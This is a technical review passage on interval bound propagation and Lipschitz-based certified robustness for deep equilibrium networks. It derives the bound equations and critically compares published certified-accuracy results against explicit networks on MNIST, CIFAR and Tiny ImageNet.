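An l-infinity ball is a box because each pixel varies between its own lower and upper limits independently of the others. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries these limits through a network to compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron. When Müller and colleagues used boxes alone on an ordinarily trained monDEQ, they certified no images at l-infinity radius 0.05. But IBP takes little enough computation to run at every training step, so training can adjust the weights to tighten the bounds. This makes certified training possible, which minimizes a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss.

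In an explicit network, IBP computes bounds layer by layer. In a DEQ, the features depend on themselves, so their bounds do too. *Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models via Interval Bound Propagation* (Wei and Kolter, 2022) therefore computes the bounds by solving a second fixed-point equation.

### Deriving the equations

Let x_lo and x_hi be the lower and upper bounds on the pixels, and z_lo and z_hi the bounds we want to find on the features. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of features and pixels. This sum is largest when the terms with positive weights use upper bounds and the terms with negative weights use lower bounds.

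To write this with matrices, let W+ be W with its negative entries set to zero and W- be W with its positive entries set to zero, so that W = W+ + W-. Split U in the same way. Since ReLU never reverses an order, the limits satisfy

z_hi = ReLU(W+ z_hi + W- z_lo + U+ x_hi + U- x_lo + b)

z_lo = ReLU(W+ z_lo + W- z_hi + U+ x_lo + U- x_hi + b).

Together, these equations form a DEQ with twice as many features, which *CerDEQ* (Li, Wang and Lin, 2022) calls the adjoint DEQ. Its weight matrix has W+ in both diagonal blocks and W- in the other two. Ordinary DEQ solvers can compute the solution, and the implicit function theorem gives its gradient.

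If z_lo, z and z_hi all start at zero and are updated together, each update keeps z between z_lo and z_hi. If the iterations converge, the final z also lies between the final z_lo and z_hi, so the solution bounds the features.

Craft's containment test also works here and does not require the iteration to converge. If applying the right-hand sides to a box gives a new box inside the original, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the original box contains a solution for each input in the ball. If the network is well-posed, this is the only solution. A program that stops the interval solver early can therefore check its answer by applying one more update and comparing the bounds.

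### Why the network's own condition is not enough

Suppose that every neuron is active at both limits, so that ReLU changes nothing. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the width d = z_hi - z_lo:

d = |W|d + |U|δ, and therefore d = (I - |W|)^(-1) |U|δ,

where δ = x_hi - x_lo, and |W| and |U| contain the absolute values of the weights. Adding the equations instead gives an equation for z_hi + z_lo that contains W itself. The doubled system thus behaves like two systems, one governed by W and one by |W|.

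The exact response of the features to the input contains (I - W)^(-1) where the width contains (I - |W|)^(-1). When the two series below converge, they show what the absolute values change:

(I - W)^(-1) = I + W + W² + ...

(I - |W|)^(-1) = I + |W| + |W|² + ...

Positive and negative feedback can cancel in the first series, but every term in the second adds to the width, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as varying independently even when they respond to the same input.

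Two neurons are enough to make the difference large. Let U = I and

W = [[0, -a], [a, 0]],

with a positive and a bias that keeps both neurons active. The first neuron excites the second, which inhibits the first. The symmetric part of I - W is I for every a, so the network is monotone with m = 1 however strong the feedback is. The exact response to the input is

(I - W)^(-1) = [[1, -a], [a, 1]] / (1 + a²).

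The largest l-infinity magnification is the larger sum of absolute values in a row, here (1 + a)/(1 + a²). It never exceeds 1.21 for any a. For the interval system, the corresponding matrix is

(I - |W|)^(-1) = [[1, a], [a, 1]] / (1 - a²),

whose rows sum to 1/(1 - a).

At a = 0.9, the true magnification of the input width is about 1.05, but the interval bound gives 10. Suppose the values of Ux + b are 4 and 1, each uncertain by ±0.1. The first feature then lies between 1.61 and 1.82, while the interval equations give 0.71 to 2.71.

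Beyond a = 1, the interval system is no longer contractive. With a = 1.1 and the same input, the equations have one solution whose upper limits lie below its lower limits. A second solution has its limits in the right order, but it is nearly useless as a bound. It validly places the first feature between 0 and 3.11, while the true range is 1.22 to 1.41. Even when the uncertainty is reduced from 0.1 to zero, the equations still have a solution with limits of 0 and 2.9.

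A contractive network can also have this problem. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) studies models that read input sequences of unlimited length, where each step of the recurrence is a step in time, not a solver iteration. It uses the matrix 0.6 × [[1, 1], [-1, 1]], which rotates a vector by 45 degrees and shrinks it to 85% of its length. The interval box still grows by a factor of 1.2 at each step, because a rotated box needs a larger upright box to contain it. An implicit layer with this matrix as W would be monotone and a contraction, but its interval iteration would have the same problem because |W| has the eigenvalue 1.2.

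Xie and Alanwar also prove that boxes lose no precision from one step to the next when the recurrent weights are nonnegative. Similarly, if an implicit layer meets the interval conditions and W has no negative entries, raising any entry of Ux + b never lowers any feature, so the feedback adds no looseness to a box around Ux + b.

The gap between the spectral norms of W and |W| grows with the size of the network. If the entries of an n × n matrix W are independent Gaussians with mean zero, the norm of |W| is about 0.4√n times that of W. This ratio is about 4 for 100 neurons and 11 for 800. Ordinary training gives the entries of W no reason to take signs that would keep the two norms close, so interval bounds will often be useless for a DEQ trained without them.

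### Treating each neuron's own feedback exactly

Some of the looseness is avoidable. Take the neuron z = ReLU(-2z + x) with x between 2.4 and 3.6, whose solutions range from 0.8 to 1.2. The equations above compute each limit of z using the opposite limit in the feedback term, as if the z on each side were a different neuron. Their only solution with the lower limit below the upper limit is the interval from 0 to 3.6.

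Jafarpour, Abate and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks*, avoid this by changing the split. They leave all the diagonal entries of W with W+, including the negative ones, and move only negative weights between different neurons to W-. For the single neuron, the equations become

z_hi = ReLU(-2 z_hi + 3.6) and z_lo = ReLU(-2 z_lo + 2.4),

with the exact limits 1.2 and 0.8 as solutions. This is valid because a neuron at its upper limit also receives its own feedback from that upper limit. The approach comes from the theory of mixed monotone systems, which separates the influences that raise each variable from those that lower it. Its authors call the doubled system the embedded network.

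The solver has to take steps small enough to preserve the order of the bounds. A damped update with step size α does this if α is at most 1/(1 + s), where s is the absolute value of the most negative diagonal entry of W. For the neuron above, s = 2, so α can be at most 1/3.

Jafarpour and colleagues compared three kinds of bounds on the outputs of a two-neuron network. A Lipschitz bound gave each output an interval of width 3. Plain IBP gave widths of 1.69 and 2.10, and the embedded network gave 1.21 and 1.39.

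In a ReLU network, a neuron with self-feedback w below 1 satisfies z = ReLU(wz + r) exactly when z = ReLU(r/(1 - w)), where r is everything else it receives. Dividing each neuron's other weights and bias by 1 - w therefore removes the self-feedback without changing the features. Plain IBP on this rescaled network is simpler than using the embedded network and gives the same bounds.

### Which conditions imply which

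Several conditions guarantee that an interval system has exactly one solution. From strictest to weakest, three of them are:

- **Norm condition.** The spectral norm of |W| is below 1. Li and colleagues use this for CerDEQ. They give the norm of the doubled matrix as the larger of the norms of W and |W|, but the norm of |W| is never the smaller one.
- **Perron–Frobenius condition.** The largest absolute eigenvalue of |W| is below 1. In *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026) prove that this makes the network well-posed. They also prove that |Δz| is at most (I - |W|)^(-1) |U||Δx| entry by entry, the same expression as the interval width when all neurons are active.
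- **l-infinity matrix-measure condition.** Each neuron i has a positive weight η_i, and for every neuron the diagonal entry W_ii plus the sum of (η_j/η_i)|W_ij| over all other neurons j is below 1. The diagonal entry keeps its sign, so negative self-feedback helps.

The first condition implies the second because no eigenvalue of a matrix is larger in absolute value than the matrix's spectral norm. The second implies the third because an eigenvector of |W|, or a slight modification of one, gives the weights η. The matrix-measure condition guarantees a unique solution for the network and for its embedded version, but not for plain IBP.

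A stricter alternative to the Perron–Frobenius condition requires the absolute weights in each row of W to sum to less than 1. Calafiore and El Ghaoui recommend it for training because the matrices that satisfy it form a convex set. The row-sum condition neither implies the norm condition nor follows from it.

The table tests five small networks.

| Network | Monotone | Matrix measure | Perron–Frobenius | Norm |
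|---|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron, w = -2 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two explicit layers, one neuron each, weight 3 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two neurons above, a = 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two neurons above, a = 1.1 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Turning and shrinking matrix | Yes | No | No | No |

The norm condition implies monotonicity, since v'Wv is at most ||W|| times the squared length of v. The other two interval conditions do not imply monotonicity, and the network with two explicit layers is a counterexample to both. Monotonicity implies none of the three conditions.

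The position of IBP-MonDEQ, Wei and Kolter's layer, is less certain. Its parameterization ensures that the interval bounds exist and are unique. The parameterization includes a parameter m, and the layer's name suggests a monotone condition on the doubled system. Such a condition would require v'|W|v to be at most (1 - m) times the squared length of v for every v, placing it between the norm condition and the Perron–Frobenius condition. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' statement that CerDEQ's weights can meet IBP-MonDEQ's convergence condition.

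For fully connected ReLU networks, the choice among the three interval conditions affects what the networks can express less than Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, where they object that IBP-MonDEQ's conditions are too restrictive. After removing self-feedback as above, one can rescale each feature, for example by halving a neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights. With suitable scaling, every network that meets the matrix-measure condition also meets the norm condition. In the network with two explicit layers, dividing the second layer's feature by 6 reduces its incoming weight from 3 to 0.5.

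The three conditions therefore allow the same set of functions, and each of these functions also has a monDEQ representation. The conditions differ in how easily training finds a good network. Convolutions limit how neurons can be rescaled because many neurons share their weights, and activations such as tanh do not allow this rescaling. No rescaling of this kind brings the two-neuron network with a = 1.1 within the conditions.

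### Building the conditions into the weights

Dividing W by the norm of |W| enforces the norm condition, but Li and colleagues found that this simple scaling made many singular values of W shrink during training to less than a ten-thousandth of the largest. The layer then behaved as if it had fewer channels.

CerDEQ instead uses five iterations of the standard Björck orthogonalization method after each update to replace W with an approximation to the nearest orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal. The software then divides W by √n, because taking the absolute value of each entry can raise the norm of an orthogonal matrix from 1 to as much as √n. In a convolution, n is the number of input channels times the number of positions in the kernel. This normalization lowered certified error on CIFAR-10 by 1.5 to 2.6 percentage points compared with two other methods.

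The division leaves very little feedback. Since ReLU never enlarges a difference, the distance between the solution z and the features ReLU(Ux + b) of an ordinary layer is at most ||W|| ||z||. With 700 features in a fully connected layer, ||W|| is at most 1/√700, so this distance is at most 3.8% of the length of z. Such a layer is defined implicitly but computes almost the same features as an explicit one. Any advantage of CerDEQ over explicit networks may therefore come more from its other design choices than from the fixed-point equation.

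Li and colleagues chose the spread of the initial weights in U so that the expected width of a layer's output does not exceed that of its input, given that ReLU on average halves the width of an interval centered on zero. In the first five epochs on CIFAR-10, this initialization gave tighter output bounds than one designed for explicit networks. CerDEQ also applies batch normalization, which rescales features using averages over a batch of images, but only to the input part of each layer. The averages for z are not available while the bounds are being computed, so CerDEQ uses learned scaling factors between 0 and 1 instead.

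The non-Euclidean monotone operator network (NEMON), from *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, enforces the matrix-measure condition directly. Starting from any square matrix T and positive weights η, one can set

W_ij = T_ij η_i/η_j for i ≠ j, and W_ii = T_ii - (|T_i1| + ... + |T_in|).

The weighted sum in the condition is then T_ii - |T_ii|, which is never positive, so training can adjust T and η freely. The construction gives each neuron enough negative self-feedback to offset the total weighted influence of the other neurons.

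The largest eigenvalue of |W| is at least as large as any diagonal entry of |W|, so a single neuron with self-feedback of -1 or below violates the Perron–Frobenius condition. NEMON needs the modified split for this reason, and the embedded network does not have this problem.

### Ordinary IBP as a special case

Davydov and colleagues proved that when an explicit network is rewritten as an implicit one with a strictly triangular W, the embedded equations give exactly the same bounds as ordinary IBP. The diagonal of W is zero, so the two splits are identical. The first layer's bounds depend only on the pixels, and the second layer's bounds depend only on the first layer's, so substituting in this order is the usual layer-by-layer calculation.

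The matrix-measure condition holds for every such network, however large its weights, because η can give each layer a sufficiently different scale. The interval solution is therefore unique, but its bounds can still be loose. The series I + |W| + |W|² + ... has only as many terms as there are layers, but its last terms contain products of the absolute weights of all layers, which can be very large. Li and colleagues observed this growth in a convolutional network, whose relative output bounds rose steeply with depth, while CerDEQ's bounds settled as the solver iterated.

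Davydov and colleagues also considered weight-tied networks of infinite depth. Under the Perron–Frobenius condition, the plain IBP bounds converge as the depth grows, and the bounds from the embedded network are at least as tight. Wei and Kolter likewise describe their solution as IBP applied to an infinitely deep, weight-tied network, and note that IBP bounds are typically unstable in deeper networks. Here the bounds still converge at infinite depth because, under the stated conditions, each iteration adds less width than the one before.

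### Certification results on MNIST

Jafarpour and colleagues used standard training for a 100-neuron NEMON, then computed several kinds of certificates for all 10,000 MNIST test images at once. They averaged the computation times over ten runs.

| Method | Seconds for 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| l-infinity Lipschitz bound | 2.25 |
| Plain IBP | 218.1 |
| Embedded network | 9.09 |
| Embedded network with direct score differences | 11.29 |

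Plain IBP certified no images at any radius tested. It also took the longest, probably because its iteration did not converge. The matrix-measure condition does not guarantee that it will. This result is weak evidence about how plain IBP would perform on networks designed for it.

The embedded network certified more images than the Lipschitz bound did, and the last method certified the most. That method directly bounds the difference between the correct score and a competing one, rather than comparing the lowest value of the first with the highest value of the second. Suppose the correct score is 5z and the other is 4z, with z between 0 and 1. Bounded separately, the correct score can be as low as 0 and the other as high as 4, so the comparison fails by 4. The difference is z, which is never negative. A sizable gap still remained between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack, especially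 at larger radii.

The best of these methods took about 1.1 milliseconds per image, compared with 13.2 seconds for Craft on a monDEQ with 100 neurons. The networks and hardware differed, but a speed difference of about 10,000 times explains why interval bounds are practical for certified training and Craft is not. Jafarpour and colleagues estimate that computing the box takes as much computation as two forward passes through the original network.

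Davydov and colleagues then included the bounds in the training loss. For each image, they computed a lower bound on the correct label's lead over every other label within the ball. They inserted these worst-case leads into the usual classification loss, which gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the ball. They trained normally for ten epochs, raised the radius to 0.1 and the weight of the robust loss to 75% over the next ten, and held both there until epoch 40.

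*Robust Training and Verification of Implicit Neural Networks* (Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues, 2022) presents training and verification algorithms that use both interval and Lipschitz bounds. At l-infinity radius 0.1, implicit networks with 100 neurons had an average certified accuracy of 83.13% and an accuracy of 85.84% under a PGD attack. Without robust training, the same architecture had only 8.04% accuracy under attack. Five-layer explicit networks trained with IBP had an average certified accuracy of 79.26%. Robust training lowered accuracy on clean images by a few percentage points for both types.

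The 2.7-point gap between certified and empirical accuracy is remarkably small for such a crude method. At the same radius, neither semidefinite programming nor Craft certified any image for an ordinarily trained monDEQ, although few of those images withstood the attack either. Certified training makes the network more robust and also changes its weights so that the bounds become nearly exact. In terms of the derivation above, it penalizes feedback that relies on cancellation between positive and negative weights.

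*Certified Robustness for Deep Equilibrium Models* (2024) states that IBP usually gives loose certified radii because errors accumulate in deep networks. This is true of ordinarily trained models, but after certified training, the bounds left few images undecided on MNIST, and CerDEQ's certified error on CIFAR-10 was less than 3 percentage points above its error under PGD. The main drawback of interval bounds is therefore that they exclude some networks. For example, the two-neuron network with a = 1.1 has no useful interval bound, although it is less sensitive to l-infinity changes than the one with a = 0.9.

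## Matched comparisons with explicit networks

Certified accuracy depends on the network, its training and the proof method, so comparing implicit and explicit networks is most informative when they are similar in size and use the same training and proof method. For l-infinity perturbations, interval bounds make this possible because they reduce to ordinary interval bound propagation (IBP) when the network is explicit. For l2 perturbations, researchers can impose the same limit on the Lipschitz constant of both kinds of network.

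### Small networks on MNIST

The largest reported advantage for implicit networks is in certified accuracy on MNIST at l-infinity radius 0.1, where they beat five-layer explicit networks by almost four points. Davydov and colleagues matched the sizes closely, with 89,710 trainable parameters for the implicit networks and 93,200 for the explicit ones. They averaged results over five networks of each kind and concluded that suitably trained implicit networks can be more robust.

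Networks with the same number of parameters can still differ in depth. An implicit network with 100 neurons uses 78,400 of its parameters to connect the 784 pixels to those neurons, which leaves about an eighth for everything else. Without its feedback, it would be an explicit network with one hidden layer. Interval bounds tend to loosen with every layer, so a five-layer explicit network has a disadvantage unrelated to fixed points. Comparing the implicit network with one- and two-layer explicit networks would show how much of the four-point gap comes from the feedback.

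### What "comparable" means for IBP-MonDEQ

Wei and Kolter claim only that IBP-MonDEQ's certified l-infinity robustness is "comparable" to that of explicit networks of similar size. Li and colleagues give IBP-MonDEQ's certified error on CIFAR-10 as 66.87% after 280 epochs of training, and compare this with their own results at radius 8/255.

At this radius, some explicit networks have higher certified error than IBP-MonDEQ and others have lower. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), which established IBP as a training method, reported 67.96%. The explicit networks that Li and colleagues trained for 200 epochs ranged from 65.58% to 66.91%. IBP-MonDEQ was about one percentage point better than the 2018 result and 1.3 points worse than the best of Li and colleagues' networks. These networks differ in size and training, so the figures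 give only a rough idea of what "comparable" means.

### CerDEQ on CIFAR-10

Li and colleagues made the most careful l-infinity comparison when they evaluated CerDEQ. Their model stacks three DEQ layers, two convolutional and one fully connected. They chose its channel count to match the number of parameters in CNN-7, a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalization. They also compared it with WideResNet and ResNeXt, two deeper designs that usually beat plain convolutional networks in ordinary training.

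All the explicit networks used Fast-IBP, a 2021 training method by Shi and colleagues that gradually raises the perturbation radius from zero and penalizes loose bounds and inactive neurons. CerDEQ used the same penalties and a similar schedule. The table gives average errors at radius 8/255 over five training runs, with the reported spread for certified error.

| Network | Clean error, 70 epochs | Certified error, 70 epochs | Clean error, 200 epochs | Certified error, 200 epochs |
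|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 56.6% | 68.81 ± 0.24% | 51.7% | 65.58 ± 0.24% |
| WideResNet | 56.7% | 68.79 ± 0.29% | 52.0% | 65.91 ± 0.14% |
| ResNeXt | 59.3% | 70.62 ± 0.59% | 53.7% | 66.91 ± 0.40% |
| CerDEQ | 53.4% | 67.21 ± 0.12% | 50.3% | 64.98 ± 0.26% |

CerDEQ had the lowest error in every column. Its lead over CNN-7 in certified error was 1.6 points after 70 epochs but 0.6 points after 200, which is about 60 of the 10,000 test images. If the spreads are standard deviations, the lead after 200 epochs is unlikely to be due to the random starting weights, but it could be from about 0.2 to 1.0 points. Training CNN-7 for 200 epochs instead of 70 lowered its certified error by 3.2 points, about five times as much as switching to CerDEQ did at 200 epochs.

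Each of these networks also mislabels about half of the clean images, whereas ordinarily trained DEQs mislabel 7% to 11%. Certified training at this radius causes the loss of accuracy, which is nearly the same for implicit and explicit networks.

A separate comparison reports errors under a 20-step PGD attack, using CerDEQ's best run.

| Network | Clean error | Error under PGD | Certified error |
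|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 52.73% | 63.7% | 66.75% |
| CNN-7 with orthogonal weights | 69.59% | 66.2% | 71.66% |
| CerDEQ, best run | 49.97% | 62.1% | 64.72% |

According to the first and third rows, the true robust accuracy is between 33.3% and 36.3% for CNN-7 and between 35.3% and 37.9% for CerDEQ. CerDEQ is probably more robust, but the ranges overlap, so the results do not prove it. The second row must contain a mistake, since an attack that may leave an image unchanged cannot produce a lower error than the clean images do.

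CNN-7's certified error in this experiment is 1.2 points higher than its five-run average of 65.58%. Li and colleagues write that the CNN used the same settings as CerDEQ here, so settings chosen for a DEQ may have raised its error. If so, the increase they caused is about twice the average gap between the two architectures.

### Do interval bounds explode only in explicit networks?

Li and colleagues attribute CerDEQ's lead to its bounds, which level off as the solver iterates, whereas a CNN's bounds widen steeply from layer to layer. They conclude that adding layers to an explicit network improves the classifier but loosens its bounds, and that DEQs avoid this trade-off.

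But each layer of a CNN has its own weights and can compute something new, whereas each iteration of a DEQ solver applies the same weights and only brings the answer closer to a solution that those weights have already fixed. Bounds that level off over the iterations show that the interval equations have a solution, which CerDEQ's weight normalization guarantees in advance, but they do not show that a DEQ gains the benefits of depth without a tradeoff.

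Stacking another DEQ layer, the counterpart of adding a layer to a CNN, can also widen the bounds. During the first five epochs on CIFAR-10, CerDEQ's final bounds were roughly 45 to 85 times as wide as the input interval. Explicit networks can also start with controlled bounds, since the Fast-IBP initialization keeps the expected width about the same from layer to layer.

The depth explanation fits some of the results. ResNeXt certified fewer images than CNN-7 at both training lengths, although it is normally the better architecture. WideResNet matched CNN-7 after 70 epochs and was only 0.3 points behind after 200. But if depth is the problem, a shallow explicit network should benefit too, and CerDEQ has only three layers, compared with seven in CNN-7.

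### Architecture or training recipe

Li and colleagues changed several parts of the CerDEQ recipe one at a time. The table shows the errors on CIFAR-10 after 70 epochs.

| Model | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|
| CerDEQ | 53.43% | 67.21 ± 0.12% |
| Spectral normalization instead of orthogonalization | 57.43% | 68.66 ± 0.15% |
| Weight normalization instead of orthogonalization | 56.34% | 69.84 ± 0.13% |
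| Jacobian regularization added | 53.05% | 67.31 ± 0.25% |
| Anderson solver for the gradient | 52.84% | 67.53 ± 0.26% |
| CNN-7, for comparison | 56.64% | 68.81 ± 0.24% |

Orthogonalizing the feedback matrix W made the largest difference. With spectral normalization instead, the DEQ matched CNN-7, and with weight normalization it was a point worse. The fixed-point equation alone therefore gave no advantage in these experiments. Jacobian regularization, which helps generic DEQs considerably, had almost no effect, perhaps because the orthogonalized weights already keep the Jacobian small. CerDEQ normally uses the phantom gradient, an approximation that takes little compute. Solving for the gradient with Anderson acceleration instead lowered the clean error slightly and raised the certified error by a similar amount.

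Orthogonalization raised the CNN's certified error from 66.75% to 71.66%, so it is not a general improvement that the CNN lacked. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the DEQ architecture performs better even under strict constraints. But in the CNN, the constraint restricts the weights that carry information from the image to the scores, while in CerDEQ it restricts only the feedback weights W and leaves the input weights U free.

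The normalization also leaves little feedback to restrict, since feedback in a fully connected layer with 700 features can change the solution by at most 3.8%. The limit is looser for convolutions because each value contributes to several overlapping patches. For them, it is one divided by the square root of the number of channels, or 12.5% for 64 channels.

Even weak feedback can widen the interval bounds considerably. To choose the initial weights, Li and colleagues derived an upper limit on how much a layer widens an interval on average:

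n_u E|U| / (2 - √n ||W||).

Here n_u is the number of inputs to each neuron, E|U| is the average size of an input weight, and n is the number of feedback connections to each neuron. The normalization keeps √n ||W|| at or below 1. When it equals 1, the feedback can double the limit on the width while changing the features by only a few percent.

The obvious control is CerDEQ with W set to zero, which would be a three-layer explicit network with the same input weights, normalization and training schedule. The parameters saved on W could be used for additional channels. If this network matched CerDEQ, the shallow design and training recipe would explain the performance, whereas a worse result would show that the feedback helps. Li and colleagues did not include this network in their comparisons, so their results do not separate the effect of the fixed-point equation from that of the rest of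 the design.

### Training cost

Comparing networks after the same number of epochs favors CerDEQ, because its epochs take longer. Li and colleagues timed each model's longest epoch on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, using an older consumer graphics card.

| Model | Training method | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | Fast-IBP | 450 |
| WideResNet | CROWN-IBP | 600 |
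| ResNeXt | Fast-IBP | 650 |
| ResNeXt | CROWN-IBP | 900 |
| CerDEQ | Its own | 877 |

CROWN-IBP is an older method that computes tighter bounds but requires more computation. Li and colleagues describe CerDEQ as requiring a comparable amount of computation to these methods. CerDEQ takes about as long as ResNeXt with CROWN-IBP, but almost twice as long as WideResNet with Fast-IBP, the method used for the explicit networks in the accuracy tables. It spends the extra time solving the fixed-point equations and orthogonalizing the weights.

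If the same ratio holds on CIFAR-10, 70 epochs of CerDEQ take as long as 136 epochs of WideResNet. WideResNet's certified error fell from 68.79% to 65.91% between epochs 70 and 200, so with equal training time it might well have fallen below CerDEQ's 67.21%. The published timings do not include CNN-7, which was the closest competitor.

### Tiny ImageNet and the "20% improvement"

On Tiny ImageNet, the comparison also includes an explicit network called an l-infinity-distance network. Each neuron outputs the l-infinity distance between its input and a vector of learned weights, plus a constant. By the triangle inequality, this output cannot change by more than the largest change in any input. The network's l-infinity Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, regardless of depth. The table lists clean error, then certified error.

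| Network | Radius 1/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 74.29% / 82.36% | 89.69% / 95.44% |
| WideResNet | 74.59% / 82.75% | Not reported |
| ResNeXt | 78.91% / 85.78% | Not reported |
| l-infinity-distance network | 78.18% / 83.69% | 88.99% / 94.22% |
| CerDEQ | 73.51% / 82.16% | 87.98% / 94.45% |

At radius 1/255, CerDEQ's certified error was 0.2 points lower than CNN-7's. Without repeated runs, this is weak evidence of an advantage, because the spread between runs on CIFAR-10 was as large.

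At radius 8/255, Li and colleagues report an improvement of nearly 20% over the explicit CNN, which is a relative figure. Certified accuracy rose from 4.56% to 5.55%, a gain of about one percentage point, or 22% relative to the small starting value. The relative gain in clean accuracy was 17%.

The l-infinity-distance network certified 5.78% of images at this radius, slightly more than CerDEQ. CerDEQ's clean accuracy was one percentage point higher, and it needed only 80 epochs of training, while Li and colleagues note that the distance network needs thousands. They took the 8/255 results for the explicit networks from another paper, so they did not control how those networks were trained. They claim the best result only among networks with regular convolutional and linear layers, and they leave the distance network out of their CIFAR-10 tables.

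No implicit network since 2022 seems to have a better certified accuracy than CerDEQ on CIFAR-10 at l-infinity radius 8/255. CerDEQ was competitive with the Fast-IBP networks of its time, by a small margin, but its comparison does not cover later training methods for explicit networks.

### Explicit Lipschitz layers as special cases

For a classifier with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the margin rule certifies a label within l2 radius 36/255 when the top score leads by more than 0.20. Computing the certificate takes no more computation than classifying the image. The hard part is training a network that satisfies the Lipschitz limit and still separates the classes by wide margins.

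Havens and colleagues proved that four types of explicit layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 are special cases of the LBEN, the equilibrium network with a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The four are convex potential layers (CPL), SDP-based Lipschitz layers (SLL), almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) and Sandwich layers. They proved the same for the monDEQ.

The simplest example is a convex potential layer with one feature:

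y = x - 2 ReLU(x + b).

Its slope is 1 where the ReLU is inactive and -1 where it is active, so it never enlarges a difference. To write it as an equilibrium network, let

z1 = x, z2 = ReLU(z1 + b) and y = z1 - 2 z2.

The first neuron has no ReLU, which the theory allows because it covers every activation with slopes between 0 and 1. With neuron weights of 1 and 2 and a Lipschitz limit of 1, the matrix in the LBEN condition is

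[[2, 0], [0, 4]] - [[0, 2], [2, 0]] - [[1, -2], [-2, 4]] - [[1, 0], [0, 0]] = 0.

The original condition requires this matrix to be positive definite, which excludes the zero matrix. Havens and colleagues therefore relaxed the condition to allow zero eigenvalues. The strict condition also guaranteed that the equation has exactly one solution, so the relaxed condition needs a separate proof of this. For explicit networks, the proof is immediate.

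For a monDEQ, the relaxed condition also gives an LBEN that computes the same function and keeps the Lipschitz limit at the known bound ||U||/m. Revay's team had already noted that every monDEQ is an LBEN if the limit is large enough, but that limit could be far above ||U||/m, and a larger limit means fewer certificates.

Havens and colleagues also derived a bound for monDEQs that give each neuron its own positive weight. These models have the weight matrix W = I - Φ(A'A + B' - B + mI), where Φ is the diagonal matrix of neuron weights. They prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most ||Φ^(-1)U||/m. In the earlier example of two separate neurons, where ||U||/m was 10 times the true constant, this bound is exact when the weights in Φ are 1 and 10.

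Because of this unification, an LBEN can reproduce any of these explicit networks along with its certificates. The best possible LBEN is therefore at least as good as the best network built from any of the four layers, although training may not find an LBEN that good.

### Certified accuracy in l2

Havens and colleagues tested this by training an explicit SLL network, converting it to an LBEN and training the LBEN for another 40 epochs with a very small learning rate. For comparison, they trained an LBEN from random weights. The SLL network was small, with four convolutional layers of 8 channels and two dense layers of 512 features. The table gives clean accuracy and certified accuracy at four l2 radii, in percent.

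| Dataset and network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SLL | 65.4 | 55.5 | 45.8 | 36.3 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from random weights | 45.1 | 36.1 | 27.7 | 20.7 | 4.3 |
| CIFAR-10, LBEN from SLL | 65.5 | 56.2 | 47.2 | 38.0 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100, SLL | 39.8 | 28.8 | 20.7 | 14.9 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-100, LBEN from random weights | 29.2 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 1.5 |
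| CIFAR-100, LBEN from SLL | 40.3 | 29.1 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 4.1 |

These percentages are not comparable with the l-infinity results for CerDEQ. An l2 radius of 36/255 is 0.14, while on CIFAR-10 the corners of the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 are at an l2 distance of 1.74 from its center.

On CIFAR-10, the LBEN trained from random weights certified 19 percentage points fewer of the images at radius 36/255 than the explicit network. The LBEN could in principle represent that network, so the shortfall comes from training. Havens and colleagues suggest that explicit convolutional networks have a helpful built-in structure and that nobody yet knows how to build the right structure into an LBEN.

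Starting from the SLL network removed the shortfall and added 0.7 to 1.7 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gain was at most 0.4 points. The converted network was also trained for 40 more epochs, and the comparison doesn't include an SLL network trained for those extra epochs, so the feedback may not account for the whole gain.

Larger filters are another possible source of the gain. The SLL layers use filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels, but the conversion requires matrix square roots, which spread each filter over the whole image. On CIFAR-10, a filter grows from 9 weights to 1,024 for each pair of channels. Havens and colleagues penalized the weights near the edges to keep the filters close to their original size, but the large filters still prevented them from extending their experiments to Tiny ImageNet.

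On MNIST, converting a monDEQ with m = 1 and ||U|| limited to 1 into an LBEN and continuing to train it raised clean accuracy from 88.6% to 92.7%, and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 63.4% to 73.1%. The LBEN's added freedom seems to matter here, although the starting point was weak. The LBEN that Revay's team trained with the same Lipschitz limit reached 97.6% clean accuracy.

All these results are far better than those for DEQs without a prescribed Lipschitz limit. Havens and colleagues estimate from an earlier graph that one such model certified about 10% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 0.01, about one-fourteenth of 36/255.

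### Removing the equilibrium layer

Two of the LBEN's three inventors have since helped design a recurrent network without an equilibrium layer (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025, *R2DN*). Recurrent models read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state from each step to the next. The design builds on the recurrent equilibrium network (REN), which solves a fixed-point equation within every time step. A REN can be built to guarantee that it gradually forgets its initial state and that its output has a prescribed Lipschitz bound.

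The robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) replaces the feedback within each time step with an explicit network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The rest of the model is linear, and its construction guarantees that it shrinks any differences it receives from the explicit network, so differences in the state die out as they travel around the loop between the two parts. The only property of the explicit network that the proof uses is its Lipschitz bound, so designers can choose among many existing architectures.

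Barbara and colleagues give three reasons for the change:

- Solving an equilibrium equation at every time step is slow, especially on graphics processors, which work best when they can do many calculations at once.
- It is unclear how to build convolutions into an equilibrium layer while keeping the guarantees.
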